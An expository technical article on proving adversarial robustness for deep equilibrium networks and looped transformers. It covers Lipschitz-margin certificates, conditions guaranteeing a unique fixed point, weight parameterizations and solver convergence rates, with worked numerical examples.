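# Certifying robustness in models defined by fixed points and iterative computation

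## Robustness certificates and models that compute by repetition

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, computes a score for each possible label, and chooses the label with the highest score. It computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation, to every entry of the result. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers can change their decision when a picture is altered too slightly for a person to notice. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples.

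*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers then proposed defences that held against the attacks of the day, and how better attacks broke many of them. The way out of this cycle is to prove that no small change to a given input can alter the decision.

Most of this work concerns networks that pass the input once through a fixed stack of layers. Other networks, now including several language models with billions of parameters, apply a single block of layers repeatedly, either until the result stops changing or for a set number of rounds. A proof about such a model has to establish whether the repetition leads to a definite result, in addition to how far a small change in the input can move that result.

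### Small changes and certificates

Whether a change to an input is small depends on how its size is measured. Suppose the input is a list of numbers x and the change is a list δ of the same length. The ℓ2 size of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single entry. The ball of radius ε around x contains every x + δ where the size of δ is at most ε. For two-dimensional inputs, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. The two sizes can differ greatly when the input has many entries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and a shift of 0.01 in every one of them has ℓ∞ size 0.01 but ℓ2 size 0.55. A radius is therefore meaningless unless the norm, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞, is also given. Size is harder to define for text because there are no small steps between words. A certificate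 for a language model has to either count edits to the text or measure changes in the vectors the model uses to represent it.

A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. A robustness certificate is a proved radius. Brau and colleagues rightly insist that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a given radius is NP-complete, and no efficient general method is known. Most practical methods are therefore incomplete, meaning that they sometimes return no proof, or too small a radius, for an input at which the network is robust.

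A certificate also shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier mislabels x, a certificate proves that it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Suppose it labels 80 of 100 images correctly and certifies 50 of those at radius ε, along with 10 of the 20 it mislabels. Its certified accuracy at ε is 50%, because the 10 mislabelled images are excluded.

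### From a lead in score to a radius

The cheapest certificates rest on a bound on how strongly a network can amplify a change. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define the Lipschitz constant of a function f as the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Let f now be the map from the input to the list of scores, with both distances in ℓ2. If the input moves by δ, the list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The worst that such a move can do to the lead of the top score over the runner-up is to lower the one and raise the other by equal amounts, and this costs √2·L‖δ‖ of the lead. The decision is therefore safe within

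(top score − runner-up) / (√2·L).

In ℓ∞ the factor is 2 instead of √2, because every score can move by the full amount. With two labels, a network often has a single score, positive for one label and negative for the other. The safe radius is then |score|/L.

The proved radius depends on L as well as on the lead. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. An ordinary 56-layer network has a lead of 10.2 at the image, but the lead falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network whose L is at most 1 by design has a proved radius of about 0.24 at the same image. By the margin rule, the ordinary network can lose its lead over so short a distance only if its L is at least about 100, so its large lead provides very little robustness.

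Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing L exactly for a trained network is NP-hard, even with two layers. An upper bound is easy to compute from the layers' operator norms. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which for ℓ2 is its largest singular value. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so L is at most the product of the layers' operator norms. Szegedy and colleagues had already bounded their networks this way, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the product as arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

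The product of the layers' norms is usually a very loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but the true constant of the two layers with a ReLU between them is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most reaches the next layer as the direction that layer stretches most, and trained layers do not line up like this. In an idealised case with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, Scaman and Virmaux find that each activation between layers lowers the achievable bound by a factor of about π, which makes the product roughly a hundred times too large for five layers. For AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the product is 3.62 × 10⁷, so a lead of 10 would certify a radius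 of only 0.0000002.

A certificate of that size is valid but useless. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore control L throughout training, through a penalty in the training objective, the parameterization of the weights, or the rule that updates them. They also train the network to produce large leads. Equilibrium networks with certificates apply the same idea to a repeated block.

### One repeated block, two kinds of model

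Let f be a block that takes a state z and the input x and returns a new state. A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state that the block returns unchanged, so z = f(z, x). In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) observed that the states of deep networks with the same weights in every layer tend to converge toward a fixed point as layers are added. They proposed computing the fixed point directly, using any method that solves f(z, x) − z = 0. An equilibrium network, also called a deep equilibrium model or DEQ, computes its output from this fixed point, as if it had infinitely many layers. Training needs only the fixed point, not the intermediate states, which reduced memory use by up to 88% in their experiments.

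The basic form, in the notation of Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, is

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), with output y = Gz.

W holds the weights that act on the state, U holds the weights that act on the input, b is a constant, σ is the activation, and G maps the state to the scores. Winston and Kolter's model, the monDEQ, restricts W so that every input has exactly one fixed point. Without some restriction, an input may have no fixed point or several.

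An equilibrium network is defined by a fixed-point equation. The limit of infinitely many layers is a good picture of it, but the equation can have a solution even when that limit does not exist. For example, the one-dimensional equation z = ReLU(−2z + 1) has exactly one solution, z = 1/3, but applying the block repeatedly from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A solver that moves only a third of the way towards the block's output at each step gets from 0 to the solution in one step.

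Looped transformers also compute by repetition, but their definition does not require the state to settle. A transformer is the standard architecture of language models. Its layers mix information between the positions of a text through a weighting operation called attention, then process each position separately. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines a looped transformer as a model that turns the input into a starting state, applies the same layers a fixed number of times, R, and reads its prediction from the final state. Such a model can predict well even if its state would not settle after more rounds.

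Models repeat layers to gain depth without adding weights. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. It repeats the middle four, and at 32 iterations the computation is 132 layers deep. The product bound works poorly for this model. A norm of only 1.1 per layer would give a bound of about 290,000, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to put into the product.

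Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sort such models by how the prompt enters the loop. In a re-read loop, the model supplies the encoded input again at every iteration. Huginn does this, as does the model in *Parcae*, which Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) designed for more stable training. In a carry loop, the input enters once, as the starting state, and later iterations receive only what the previous iteration passes on. Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, uses a carry loop. So does the model in *LoopUS*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, who convert an existing language model into an encoder, a looped block and a decoder. The details below come from Olszowiec and colleagues.

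| Model | Loop | Layers in the repeated block | Iterations in training | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B | re-read | 4 | random, mean 32 | random |
| Parcae, 1.3B | re-read | 8 | random, mean 8 | random |
| Ouro, 1.4B and 2.6B | carry | 24 and 48 | 4 | embedded prompt |
| LoopUS, 1.7B | carry | 25 | up to 20 | encoder output |

The type of loop is a design choice, and the same pretrained model can be converted into either type. LoopUS started from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary pretrained transformer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes converting the base version of that model to make three passes through its 28 layers, this time with the token embeddings fed back in, which makes it a re-read loop. Equilibrium networks are re-read loops by definition, since x appears in the equation that the state must satisfy.

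### When repetition must settle

A theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 gives the simplest guarantee of convergence. Fix the input, and suppose that the block is a contraction: for some q below 1, in one fixed norm,

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ q ‖z − z′‖ for all states z and z′.

Then f has exactly one fixed point z*, and repetition reaches it from any starting state. Write z⁽ᵏ⁾ for the state after k rounds. The first step has length ‖z⁽¹⁾ − z⁽⁰⁾‖, the next is at most q times as long, the one after that at most q² times, and so on. The steps still to come after round k therefore add up to at most a geometric series, which gives the error bound

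‖z⁽ᵏ⁾ − z*‖ ≤ qᵏ/(1 − q) · ‖z⁽¹⁾ − z⁽⁰⁾‖.

The same argument shows that the remaining error is at most q/(1 − q) times the latest step. At q = 0.5 the error is no larger than the latest step, but at q = 0.99 it can be up to 99 times as large. A small last step is therefore weak evidence that the iteration is close to the fixed point unless q is known.

The block in a carry loop contains no x, so if it is a contraction, the theorem implies that all prompts of a given length lead to the same fixed point, and each further iteration removes more of the prompt from the state. A contractive re-read loop instead has a fixed point for each input. Geiping and colleagues argue for re-reading on related grounds, comparing the loop to gradient descent, which improves a solution step by step and must use the data at every step.

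For the basic form with ReLU, an operator norm of W below 1 makes the block a contraction in ℓ2, with q equal to that norm. A spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue of W) below 1 is a weaker condition. It means that disturbances die out eventually under repeated multiplication, but they can grow first. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5 and operator norm just over 10. Applied repeatedly to the vector (0, 1), it gives a first coordinate of 10, 10, 7.5 and 5 in the first four rounds, and about 0.2 after ten. If a classifier stopped after two rounds, this disturbance would be ten times its original size.

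The stability test in Prairie and colleagues is of the eventual kind. They split Parcae's update into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder, drop the remainder, and require a spectral radius below 1 for the matrix that acts on the state. Their training runs support the test as a guide to avoiding blow-up: the runs that diverged had learned a value of 1 or more. It does not make the whole block a contraction, because the part they drop contains the transformer layers. (They sometimes call the quantity a spectral norm, which is another name for the operator norm. In Parcae the matrix is diagonal, and for diagonal matrices the two numbers agree.)

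### A network small enough to check by hand

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, illustrate their verification method on an equilibrium network with two inputs and two state coordinates, z₁ and z₂:

- W = 0.1 · [[5, −1], [1, 5]]
- U = 0.1 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]
- σ = ReLU, b = 0, and y = z₁ − z₂

The decision is class 1 if y is positive and class 0 otherwise. Take the input x = (0.2, 0.5). Then Ux = (0.07, 0.03), and every round multiplies the current state by W, adds this vector and applies the ReLU, which changes nothing here because all entries stay positive. Starting from zero:

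| Round | z₁ | z₂ | Length of step | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0700 | 0.0300 | 0.0762 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.1020 | 0.0520 | 0.0388 | 0.0500 |
| 3 | 0.1158 | 0.0662 | 0.0198 | 0.0496 |
| Fixed point | 0.1231 | 0.0846 | 0 | 0.0385 |

W rotates the plane by about 11 degrees and multiplies every length by √0.26 ≈ 0.51. Its operator norm and spectral radius are therefore both 0.51, so Banach's theorem applies with q = 0.51 for every input x. The theorem bounds the error by 0.0404 after two rounds, when the actual error is 0.0388, and it guarantees an error below one millionth after eighteen rounds. With the ReLU inactive, the fixed point also solves two linear equations, which give y = 1/26 exactly.

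The score overshoots to 0.05 in the second round and then comes down towards this value. A looped model using the same block with R = 2 would reach the same decision, but from a score 30% higher than the equilibrium score. The numerator of the margin rule would differ, and in general so would L, so a radius proved for the equilibrium network does not necessarily hold for the model that stops after two rounds.

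## When a fixed-point model has exactly one output

The margin rule compares the scores at an input with the scores at its neighbours, so it requires every input to have exactly one list of scores. A network with a fixed stack of layers always meets this requirement, but an equilibrium network may not. *Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with the one-dimensional equation z = ReLU(az + c). When a = 2 and c = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 solve the equation. When a = 2 and c = 1, there is no solution, because 2z + 1 exceeds z for every z ≥ 0.

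Suppose that c is the input x, and that the network chooses between two classes by the sign of y = z − 0.5. At x = −1 the two fixed points give scores of −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to different classes, so the answer depends on where the solver starts. Moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 reduces the number of outputs from two to zero. The network has no Lipschitz constant because it doesn't define a function from inputs to scores. Fixing the solver and its starting state would define a function wherever the solver converges, but a certificate would then have to cover the solver's steps as well as the equation.

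El Ghaoui and colleagues call W well-posed for an activation σ if z = σ(Wz + c) has exactly one solution for every vector c. Here c stands for Ux + b, which may not take every value in a particular network, so the condition can be stronger than that network needs. But it depends only on W and σ, so it doesn't restrict U, b or G during training.

Inspecting the fixed point that a solver finds does not show whether it is the only one. Differentiating the fixed-point equation requires I − J to be invertible at that point, where J is the derivative of the block with respect to the state. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (2026) warns against mistaking this local condition for a guarantee of existence, uniqueness or convergence. In the example above, at x = −1 and z = 1, J is 2 and I − J is −1, so the gradient exists even though there is another fixed point at 0. *Deep learning from a control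 vantage point* (2026) still lists choosing weights that guarantee a solution among the key challenges for these networks.

### Limits on the size of the weights

The simplest sufficient condition comes from Banach's theorem and requires that the operator norm of W be below 1 and that the activation never increase the ℓ2 distance between two vectors. El Ghaoui and colleagues instead use the matrix |W|, whose entries are the absolute values of the entries of W. Because |W| has no negative entries, it has a real, non-negative eigenvalue that no other eigenvalue exceeds in absolute value, called the Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue. If this eigenvalue is below 1, then W is well-posed.

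This is because the difference Δ between two states shrinks under repeated updates. If the activation acts on each coordinate separately and has slopes between −1 and 1, one round produces a new difference of at most |W||Δ| in every coordinate. After k rounds the difference is at most |W|ᵏ|Δ|, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so plain repetition converges to a single fixed point. A cruder version of the test requires only that the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1. For ReLU, the cruder test is in principle just as general, since rescaling the coordinates turns any network that passes the eigenvalue test into an equivalent one that passes the cruder test.

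A matrix can pass either the norm test or the Perron–Frobenius test and fail the other. A rotation by 45 degrees, scaled by 0.9, has norm 0.9 but a Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of 1.27, because taking absolute values removes the cancellation between its entries. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0.5) has norm 3.04 but a Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of 0.5.

Both tests are also far stricter than necessary for common activations, because they treat large negative weights as just as dangerous as large positive ones. For example, z = ReLU(−5z + c) has one solution for every c, because the left side rises with z and the right side never does. El Ghaoui and colleagues show that a triangular W is well-posed for ReLU exactly when all its diagonal entries are below 1, no matter how negative they are or how large the off-diagonal entries are. The Perron–Frobenius test rejects any such matrix with a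 diagonal entry of −1 or less. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) still uses this test to ensure that a controller has one response to each measurement.

Using the signs requires the stronger assumption that the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, as they do for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. The assumption is necessary because with σ(v) = −v and W = −1, the equation becomes z = z − c, which has no solution unless c is zero, even though W is negative. GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations common in transformers, have slopes slightly below 0 in some places and slightly above 1 in others, so they violate both this assumption and the earlier ones.

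### The fixed point as a zero of two monotone operators

Winston and Kolter obtain a looser condition by rewriting the fixed-point equation. Let f be a convex function of one variable. Its proximal operator takes a number v to the z that minimises

½(v − z)² + f(z).

ReLU is the proximal operator of the function that is 0 for z ≥ 0 and infinite for z < 0, since it maps each number to the nearest non-negative number. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, prove that an activation has slopes between 0 and 1 exactly when it is the proximal operator of some convex function f. One can therefore show that an activation is a proximal operator by checking its slopes, without working out f.

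At the minimum, v − z must equal the slope of f at z or, where f has a kink or a boundary, one of its possible slopes there. Write ∂f(z) for the set of these slopes, coordinate by coordinate. Substituting v = Wz + Ux + b shows that z is a fixed point exactly when

0 ∈ F(z) + ∂f(z), where F(z) = (I − W)z − (Ux + b).

For ReLU, this means that each coordinate of z equals the corresponding coordinate of Wz + Ux + b if that value is positive, and is zero otherwise.

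An operator F is monotone if (F(z) − F(z′))ᵀ(z − z′) ≥ 0 for all z and z′, which generalises the idea of a function that never decreases. The operator ∂f is always monotone, because the slopes of a convex function never fall. F is strongly monotone with margin m if the same product is at least m‖z − z′‖². Since F is linear apart from a constant, this is a condition on the weights:

I − W ⪰ mI, meaning Δᵀ(I − W)Δ ≥ m‖Δ‖² for every vector Δ.

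If m is positive, F + ∂f resembles a function whose slope is at least m everywhere, and such a function crosses zero exactly once.

The proof of existence uses a damped step, which moves from z to z − αF(z) for a small α and then applies the proximal operator of αf. For ReLU, this operator is again ReLU. The states that the step leaves unchanged are exactly the zeros of F + ∂f. Let L be the operator norm of I − W. The move multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L², and the proximal operator never increases it. For α below 2m/L², the step is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point by Banach's theorem, even if the block itself is not a contraction. In the earlier equation z = ReLU(−2z + 1), both m and L are 3. At α = 1/3 the factor is 0, which is why the damped solver reached the solution in one step. Winston and Kolter also use faster methods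 based on the same splitting into two operators, which the next section covers.

Every W with norm q below 1 satisfies the monotone condition with a margin of at least 1 − q. Some matrices with much larger norms also satisfy it. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0) has norm 4, but ΔᵀWΔ is zero for every Δ, so its margin is 1.

### Weighting the coordinates

The monotone condition still rejects some harmless matrices. Take the slice of examples that Revay and colleagues use, at the point

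W = [[0, 3], [0, 0.5]].

The second coordinate of the state depends only on itself, with weight 0.5, so it has one equilibrium value. The first coordinate depends only on the second, so it also has one equilibrium value. Yet the norm of W is 3.04. The symmetric part of I − W, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose, is [[1, −1.5], [−1.5, 0.5]]. Its determinant is −1.75, so no positive margin exists.

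Revay and colleagues require only that some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ

positive definite, meaning that Δᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δ is positive for every nonzero Δ. With Λ = I this is the monotone condition. With Λ = diag(1, α) the matrix for the example becomes

[[2, −3], [−3, α]],

and its determinant, 2α − 9, is positive for every α above 4.5. W therefore passes. At α = 9 the weighting amounts to measuring the second coordinate in units a third as large. The weight of 3 becomes a weight of 1 in the new units, and the ordinary monotone condition then holds.

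Λ has to be diagonal because the activation acts on each coordinate separately. The uniqueness proof shows where this enters. Suppose that z and z′ are both fixed points for the same input, and let Δ = z − z′. Before the activation, their difference is WΔ. Because the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, each Δᵢ has the same sign as (WΔ)ᵢ, or is zero, and is no larger in size. Hence

Δᵢ((WΔ)ᵢ − Δᵢ) ≥ 0 for every coordinate i.

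Multiplying each inequality by the positive weight λᵢ and adding them up gives Δᵀ(ΛW − Λ)Δ ≥ 0. But the condition on W implies Δᵀ(Λ − ΛW)Δ > 0 unless Δ = 0. So Δ = 0, and the two fixed points are the same.

Existence follows from the damped step as before, with lengths and products weighted by Λ. Revay and colleagues give two other arguments, but neither covers every W that meets their condition. In one, they identify the fixed point with the minimum of a strongly convex function, which is correct only if ΛW is symmetric. For example, if W has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), with ReLU, Λ = I and c = (1, 1), the minimum is at (1, 1) but the only fixed point is (1, 0). In the other, they claim that a related differential equation is contracting in some fixed norm, but the same W is a counterexample. The theorem is still true, but its proof has to use monotone operators.

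The weighted condition is the loosest test in this section, but it is not always necessary for well-posedness. For ReLU, the theory of linear complementarity problems gives an exact criterion. W is well-posed if and only if every principal minor of I − W is positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting any set of rows and the matching columns. An n × n matrix has 2ⁿ − 1 principal minors, so the criterion is of little use for training.

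### A condition for changes in every pixel

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, develop a counterpart of the monotone condition for the ℓ∞ norm. They call the resulting model NEMON. For a vector η of positive weights, they define the matrix measure

μ(W) = the maximum over rows i of wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ| ηⱼ/ηᵢ,

and prove that the network has exactly one fixed point if μ(W) < 1 and the activation has slopes between 0 and 1. The formula is a row sum in which the diagonal entry keeps its sign, so a negative diagonal entry makes room for larger entries elsewhere in the row. Any W that passes the Perron–Frobenius test passes this one for some η. Any W that passes this one also satisfies the weighted condition for some Λ, because the diagonal of I − W then outweighs the rest of each row after rescaling.

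The tests compare as follows on the three matrices used so far.

| Condition | Slopes of the activation | 0.9 × rotation by 45° | [[0, 3], [0, 0.5]] | [[0, 4], [−4, 0]] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator norm below 1 | −1 to 1 | passes | fails | fails |
| Perron–Frobenius eigenvalue of \|W\| below 1 | −1 to 1 | fails | passes | fails |
| I − W ⪰ mI, m > 0 | 0 to 1 | passes | fails | passes |
| μ(W) < 1 for some η | 0 to 1 | fails | passes | fails |
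| 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ positive definite for some Λ | 0 to 1 | passes | passes | passes |

NEMON's condition is therefore not looser than the monotone one, only different. Its advantage is a direct bound on sensitivity in ℓ∞. With all weights ηᵢ equal to 1, the fixed points z and z′ for inputs x and x′ satisfy

‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖U‖ / (1 − max(μ(W), 0)) · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖U‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of U. Multiplying by the same quantity for G gives a Lipschitz constant for the scores. A negative μ(W) earns no extra credit, since an activation with slope zero cuts off the feedback that would have damped the change.

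For the two-coordinate network of Müller and colleagues, μ(W) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and ‖U‖ = 0.2, so by the bound the state moves by at most 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 times the change in the input. The score y = z₁ − z₂ can move twice as far as either coordinate, which gives L = 1. At x = (0.2, 0.5) the score is 1/26, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.038. No ReLU switches off near this input, so the true distance to the decision boundary can be found by solving linear equations. It is 1/12, or 0.083, and the certified radius is a little less than half of that.

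The looser test made a small difference to accuracy in trained networks. Jafarpour and colleagues trained models with 100 state coordinates on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average best accuracy over five runs was 97.72% for NEMON, 97.62% for the monotone condition and 97.21% for the row-sum version of El Ghaoui and colleagues' test. Penalizing the sensitivity bound during training lowered it by two orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, NEMON also had larger certified ℓ∞ radii than a monDEQ, but the comparison was uneven because the monDEQ's bound was for ℓ2. Converting it to ℓ∞ multiplied it by the square root of the number of input entries, about 55 for these images. NEMON also did better under a direct attack, a result that doesn't depend on this conversion.

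### Weights that satisfy the condition by construction

A condition on W is useful only if W still meets it after training. Winston and Kolter note that many layers satisfy the monotone condition at the start, but gradient steps normally make W violate it. One remedy is to adjust W after every step so that it meets the condition again. For the weighted condition, this means solving an optimisation problem over matrix inequalities. Revay and colleagues report that this becomes a major bottleneck even at around 100 activations. They cite an earlier method that imposed a similar inequality on ordinary networks and made training almost fifty times slower.

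The alternative is to write W as a formula whose every value is allowed. Winston and Kolter use

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where A and B are arbitrary square matrices. The part B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign, so it contributes nothing to Δᵀ(I − W)Δ. What remains is m‖Δ‖² + ‖AΔ‖², which is at least m‖Δ‖². Conversely, every W with margin m has this form. Its symmetric part falls short of (1 − m)I by a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, every such matrix can be written as AᵀA, and B − Bᵀ can supply any skew-symmetric part.

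Revay and colleagues add a positive diagonal matrix Ψ:

W = I − Ψ(VᵀV + εI + S).

Here V is arbitrary, S is skew-symmetric and ε is a small positive constant. The diagonal entries of Ψ are exponentials of free numbers, which keeps them positive. With Λ = Ψ⁻¹, the product Λ(I − W) is VᵀV + εI + S, so the weighted condition holds automatically. In the worked example with α = 9, Ψ is diag(1, 1/9), S is [[0, −1.5], [1.5, 0]], and VᵀV + εI is [[1, −1.5], [−1.5, 4.5]]. NEMON with equal weights instead constructs W from any matrix T by subtracting from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row, then adding a chosen γ below 1 to each diagonal entry, which ensures that μ(W) ≤ γ.

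An ordinary optimiser can now adjust A and B, or V, S and Ψ, without constraints, and the network is well-posed after every step. The gradients also exist, because I − JW is invertible, as differentiating the fixed point requires. Here J is now the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. If I − JW were not invertible, some nonzero u would satisfy u = JWu. Then uᵢ((Wu)ᵢ − uᵢ) would be at least 0 in every coordinate, which the uniqueness argument rules out.

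The constraint does little harm to accuracy or training speed on small problems. In Revay and colleagues' MNIST experiments, an unconstrained equilibrium network had a test error of 2.08% and took 16.1 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 2.04% and 14.4 seconds for a monDEQ and 2.03% and 14.9 seconds with the weighted condition. These results don't show that the extra freedom of the weighted condition improves accuracy. Winston and Kolter likewise found that accuracy was insensitive to m between 0.01 and 1, and used m = 1 throughout. Their best CIFAR-10 model, which had about a million parameters and was trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, reached 89.0% accuracy.

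Even when a fixed point is guaranteed to exist, the solver must still find it. Winston and Kolter also trained equilibrium networks of the same structure using Broyden's method, a general-purpose root finder, instead of a splitting method. Training diverged within a few epochs with both unconstrained and monotone weights.

### Weights that depend on the input

So far W has been the same for every input. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, let the input determine it, extending an approach from their shorter paper *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026). Their starting point is the differential equation

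dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b),

which comes to rest exactly at the fixed points of the network. They look for weights that make it contracting, so that any two solutions approach each other exponentially in one fixed norm. This is a stricter requirement than the weighted condition, and the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0) fails it. In return, following the differential equation leads to the fixed point without the matrix inversion that some splitting methods need. For symmetric W the requirement is simply that the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

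Their test for contraction also has an exact free form,

W = 2√(1 − c) · DSK − D²K²,

where D is diagonal with positive entries, K is symmetric and positive definite, S has operator norm at most 1, and c > 0 is the rate of contraction. In their image classifiers, small feedforward networks read the input and produce D, S and K, as well as the vector that replaces Ux + b. For any one input the resulting W is an ordinary matrix that passes the test, so the fixed point is still unique.

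With a constant W, the weighted condition limits the output's sensitivity to the input by one finite Lipschitz constant for all inputs. This can fail when W depends on the input, because a change in the input then also changes the factor that multiplies the state, and the effect grows with the size of the state. An example is z = ReLU(½ sin(x)·z + x) for positive x. The weight never exceeds ½, and the unique solution is z = x/(1 − ½ sin x). At x = 2πk the slope of this function is 1 + πk, which grows without limit as k increases. Gokhale and colleagues therefore prove only a local bound. There is a finite Lipschitz constant around each input, but it depends on where the input lies. They regard this as an advantage, because the network can represent functions that no globally Lipschitz model can.

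The accuracy results are good for the size of the models. On MNIST their network has 89,000 parameters and reaches 99.33%, against 99.1% for a monDEQ with 84,000. The figures for CIFAR-10 are:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | With augmented training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| monDEQ, single convolution | 172,000 | 74.0% | – |
| monDEQ, larger single convolution | 854,000 | – | 82.0% |
| monDEQ, three resolutions | about 1 million | – | 89.0% |
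| Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 78.27% | 82.30% |

Gokhale and colleagues do not include Winston and Kolter's 89.0% model in their comparison. The new network matches a monDEQ more than six times its size, but not the best one. Their comparison also has no version of the new network with constant weights, so the gain could come partly from the feedforward networks that generate W.

The trade is less attractive for certification. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite Lipschitz constant over all images exists, but it still has to be computed and may be large. Gokhale and colleagues compare the models on ordinary accuracy and give no certified radii.

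## Reaching the fixed point and accounting for numerical error

As the equation z = ReLU(−2z + 1) showed, repeating the block may never reach its only fixed point. It can even lead further and further away. Take

W = [[0, −3], [3, 0]]

with the identity as the activation, so that the block maps z to Wz + c, where c again stands for Ux + b. The symmetric part of I − W is the identity, so the margin m is 1 and there is one fixed point for every c. But W turns the plane by 90 degrees and triples every length. The distance to the fixed point triples in every round, and after ten rounds an error of 0.001 has grown to 59.

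A solver that moves only a tenth of the way towards the block's output at each step multiplies the error by 0.9I + 0.1W instead. The two parts of this matrix act at right angles, so each step scales the error by √(0.81 + 0.09) ≈ 0.949, and 44 steps reduce it tenfold. If the solver moves a fifth of the way, the factor is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the state circles the fixed point without getting any closer. A certificate for an equilibrium network therefore needs a theorem about its solver as well as one about its weights.

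### Two solvers with guaranteed rates

The damped step from the existence proof for monDEQs is called forward-backward splitting. With step size α it computes

z⁺ = prox((1 − α)z + α(Wz + c)),

where prox is the proximal operator of αf. For ReLU that is ReLU itself, but for tanh each coordinate has to solve z + α(artanh z − z) = v, which gives tanh v only when α = 1. By the earlier proof, each step multiplies the error by at most √(1 − 2αm + α²‖I − W‖²), so the solver converges for α below 2m/‖I − W‖². In the example the limit is 2/10, exactly where the circling began. The best guaranteed rate comes from α = m/‖I − W‖². Writing κ for ‖I − W‖/m, the factor is then √(1 − 1/κ²).

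Winston and Kolter also use Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for every positive α. It keeps an auxiliary vector u next to the state z and repeats four operations:

1. v = 2z − u
2. w = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹(v + αc)
3. u⁺ = 2w − v
4. z⁺ = prox(u⁺)

(One displayed equation in their paper has a minus sign before αc. Their algorithm listing has the correct plus.)

To see why any α works, follow the difference between two runs. Let h be the difference between their vectors w, and let a = (I − W)h. The difference between their vectors v is h + αa, and operation 3 turns it into h − αa. Expanding the squares gives

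‖h − αa‖² = ‖h + αa‖² − 4α hᵀa.

Since hᵀa is at least m‖h‖², and ‖h + αa‖ is at most (1 + α‖I − W‖)‖h‖, the difference is multiplied by at most √(1 − 4αm/(1 + α‖I − W‖)²). The remaining operations replace u by 2·prox(u) − u, which has slopes between −1 and 1 and so never increases a distance. At α = 1/‖I − W‖ the guaranteed factor is √(1 − 1/κ). In the rotation example the actual factor at this α is 0.72, so about seven steps reduce the error tenfold, compared with 44 for the damped solver.

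The difference matters more when κ is large, because the number of steps grows with κ² for forward-backward splitting but only with κ for Peaceman–Rachford. In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) trained a monDEQ with 100 state coordinates on MNIST. This model has m = 0.227 and ‖I − W‖ = 1.845, so κ is 8.1. By the bounds, shrinking the error by a factor of 100,000 takes at most about 1,500 forward-backward steps or 175 Peaceman–Rachford steps.

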